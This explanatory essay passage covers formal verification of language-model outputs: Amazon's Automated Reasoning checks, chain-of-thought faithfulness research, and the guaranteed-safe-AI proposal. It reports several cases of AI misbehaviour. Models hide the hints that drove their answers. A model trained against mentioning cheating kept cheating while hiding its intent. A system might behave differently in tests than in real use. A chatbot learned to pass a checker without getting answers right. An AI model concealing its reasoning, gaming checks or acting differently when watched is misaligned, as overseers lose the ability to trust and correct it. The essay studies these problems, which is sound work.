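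The service may leave an answer unapproved because it judged the answer wrong, because it found the answer possible but unproved, or because the three translations disagreed. The older systems often reached no verdict, LINC in 696 of the 1,689 runs and Logic-LM in 1,149. An and colleagues argue that a bank or an airline can send undecided answers to a person, whereas a wrong approval causes harm. This is a good argument for a cautious filter, provided the organisation can afford to review most answers by hand.

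The chatbot can also revise an answer using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, the service approved 9 per cent of answers before revision and 46 per cent after three rounds. This shows that the chatbot got better at passing the service's check, but not that all the newly approved answers were right.

All these results come from Amazon. The modified test data are not public, so outsiders can test the service but cannot repeat this experiment exactly. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice. Singh and colleagues are not independent either, since five of the eight work at AWS.

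Amazon's documentation is more restrained than its announcement. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. For example, a student's claim that a fake doctor's note allows late homework might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also reports its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's software has to act on them.

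### Checking the formalisation itself

In June 2026, AWS added tools for improving formal policies. AWS said in its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), that the quality of the results depends on how well the policy is defined. An and colleagues tested this with Ryanair's refund policy. After people spent several hours correcting the formal version, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent.

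The test was small, with 62 cases, and people had been able to use about two thirds of them while revising the policy. Only 18 of the answers were wrong. A checker that approved 15 per cent of wrong answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of those 18.

Some of the difficulties came from the policy rather than the translation. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes people who travelled anyway. The airline has to decide this, because no translation can settle it, however good the model is.

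People who review a formal rule need to understand what it permits. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that derives a precise description of the requests a cloud access control policy allows and has a language model simplify it. The tool then measures how closely the simplified description matches the policy, and uses the original if the match is too poor. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy at reviewing policy changes from 39 to 93 per cent on the hardest sub-task. This result is encouraging because it measures how well reviewers performed rather than whether they liked the explanation.

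*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to automate the review. It uses linguistic analysis to derive possible meanings of a sentence and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. Otherwise, it reports that it found no equivalent meaning, that the formula was invalid or that the check was inconclusive. The certificate assumes that every derived meaning is an acceptable reading of the sentence. If the sentence is ambiguous, the method could still certify a reading that the writer did not intend.

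### What a solver or proof checker can explain

A solver's explanation lists the rules and facts behind its conclusion. In the park example, the faulty proof would include the rule that a credit costs $1. A reader could find the mistake by comparing that rule with the written policy, but not from the word "valid" alone. As in the driving example, the explanation is faithful only to the symbolic step, so it does not show why the language model misread the policy.

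It can still be very useful for finding errors. In the Ryanair test, a passenger had been denied boarding on a flight that operated, and the chatbot said that a refund was due. Amazon's service reported that the stated facts were impossible under the policy and returned two conflicting rules. One denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel when their flight operated, and the other granted them to anyone denied boarding. The formalisation had missed an exception that appeared later in the document.

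AlphaProof can't explain why it tried a particular lemma, but this may not matter to a mathematician, because the Lean proof shows why the theorem is true. The reasons for a choice matter more when a language model chooses among tools. Chiatti and colleagues note that models can choose the wrong tool or misread its result, and that these errors can spread through later steps. Even a complete record of a calculator's steps would not explain why the model used the calculator instead of looking up the refund policy.

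### Does a model's written reasoning reflect its computation?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer, so it is not a reliable explanation of the neural component.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for an answer that the model had apparently taken from the hint.

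Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both questions and argued for it each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention most of the hints in the other experiment, so the result depends heavily on the test.

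Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. In 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took real work to use, and found that models nearly always wrote that work out. A model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing it down, whereas it can copy an answer from a note without mentioning it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) also found that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to predict from its text. These results support using written reasoning to look for misbehaviour, but they don't show that the reasoning is complete.

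Training can also make the text less reliable. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of the text and often kept cheating. A developer who wants honest reasoning for audits therefore has a reason not to train the model on how that reasoning looks.

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks written reasoning by translating each step into logic, identifying the premises it uses and testing whether it follows. This can expose a flawed argument behind a correct answer. However, a model that copied the answer from a hint and then wrote a flawless derivation would also pass, so the check cannot establish that the argument produced the answer.

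### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, which would require proofs about the real-world effects of powerful AI systems. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may bound the probability of harm instead.

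The strongest argument for this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to trust the AI. A capable system could behave well in every test and badly later, possibly because it can tell tests from real use. But if it has to submit a proof with each plan or control program, a small, well-understood checker can reject everything unproved. Lean already checks AlphaProof's mathematical proofs this way. Finding proofs used to be difficult, and AI is making it much easier. People could then concentrate on the world model and the specification, which they can at least read, unlike the parameters of a neural network.

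The first difficulty is writing those two parts. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, said in an interview for El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* that defining what to prove has traditionally been by far the hardest part. He thinks language models can now draft formal specifications from documents, though imperfectly. People will have to review a model's description of an electricity grid very carefully if it can misread even the price of a park credit.

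Andrew Dickson makes a more fundamental objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and he argues that the threats people worry about most involve physical and social systems too complex to model accurately. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous, for example, engineers would need to know which sequences can harm people, and nobody has a complete theory of that. Social harms are no easier to model, since a specification that a chatbot must not manipulate anyone would need a definition of manipulation and a model of how people respond to what they read.

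Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, replied to such critiques in 2025. Defenders of the approach generally argue that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for every behaviour engineers consider possible, as the shields for cars and water tanks do. The specification can also be limited to a particular task, such as keeping a grid's voltage within limits, instead of trying to exclude all harm. And if sensors show that the world no longer matches the model, a simple backup can take over.

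These replies work well for software and for engineered systems with known physics, but less well for the DNA machine, where a model that allowed for every possible danger might forbid nearly every order. For persuasion, it isn't clear what sensor would detect a departure from the model. The defenders' best reply there is that other methods don't offer guarantees either, which is true but doesn't show that their own method does.

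The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has been developing the approach since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple. In the original plan, one group of researchers would build mathematical tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A new organisation would develop AI that could use these tools, and other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy and healthcare.

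ARIA changed this plan in late 2025. It dropped an £18 million award for the new organisation because general-purpose AI models were improving quickly, and it put more emphasis on the mathematical tools. If commercial models can write the proofs, the programme's success will depend mainly on whether people can produce world models and specifications that they have good reason to trust.
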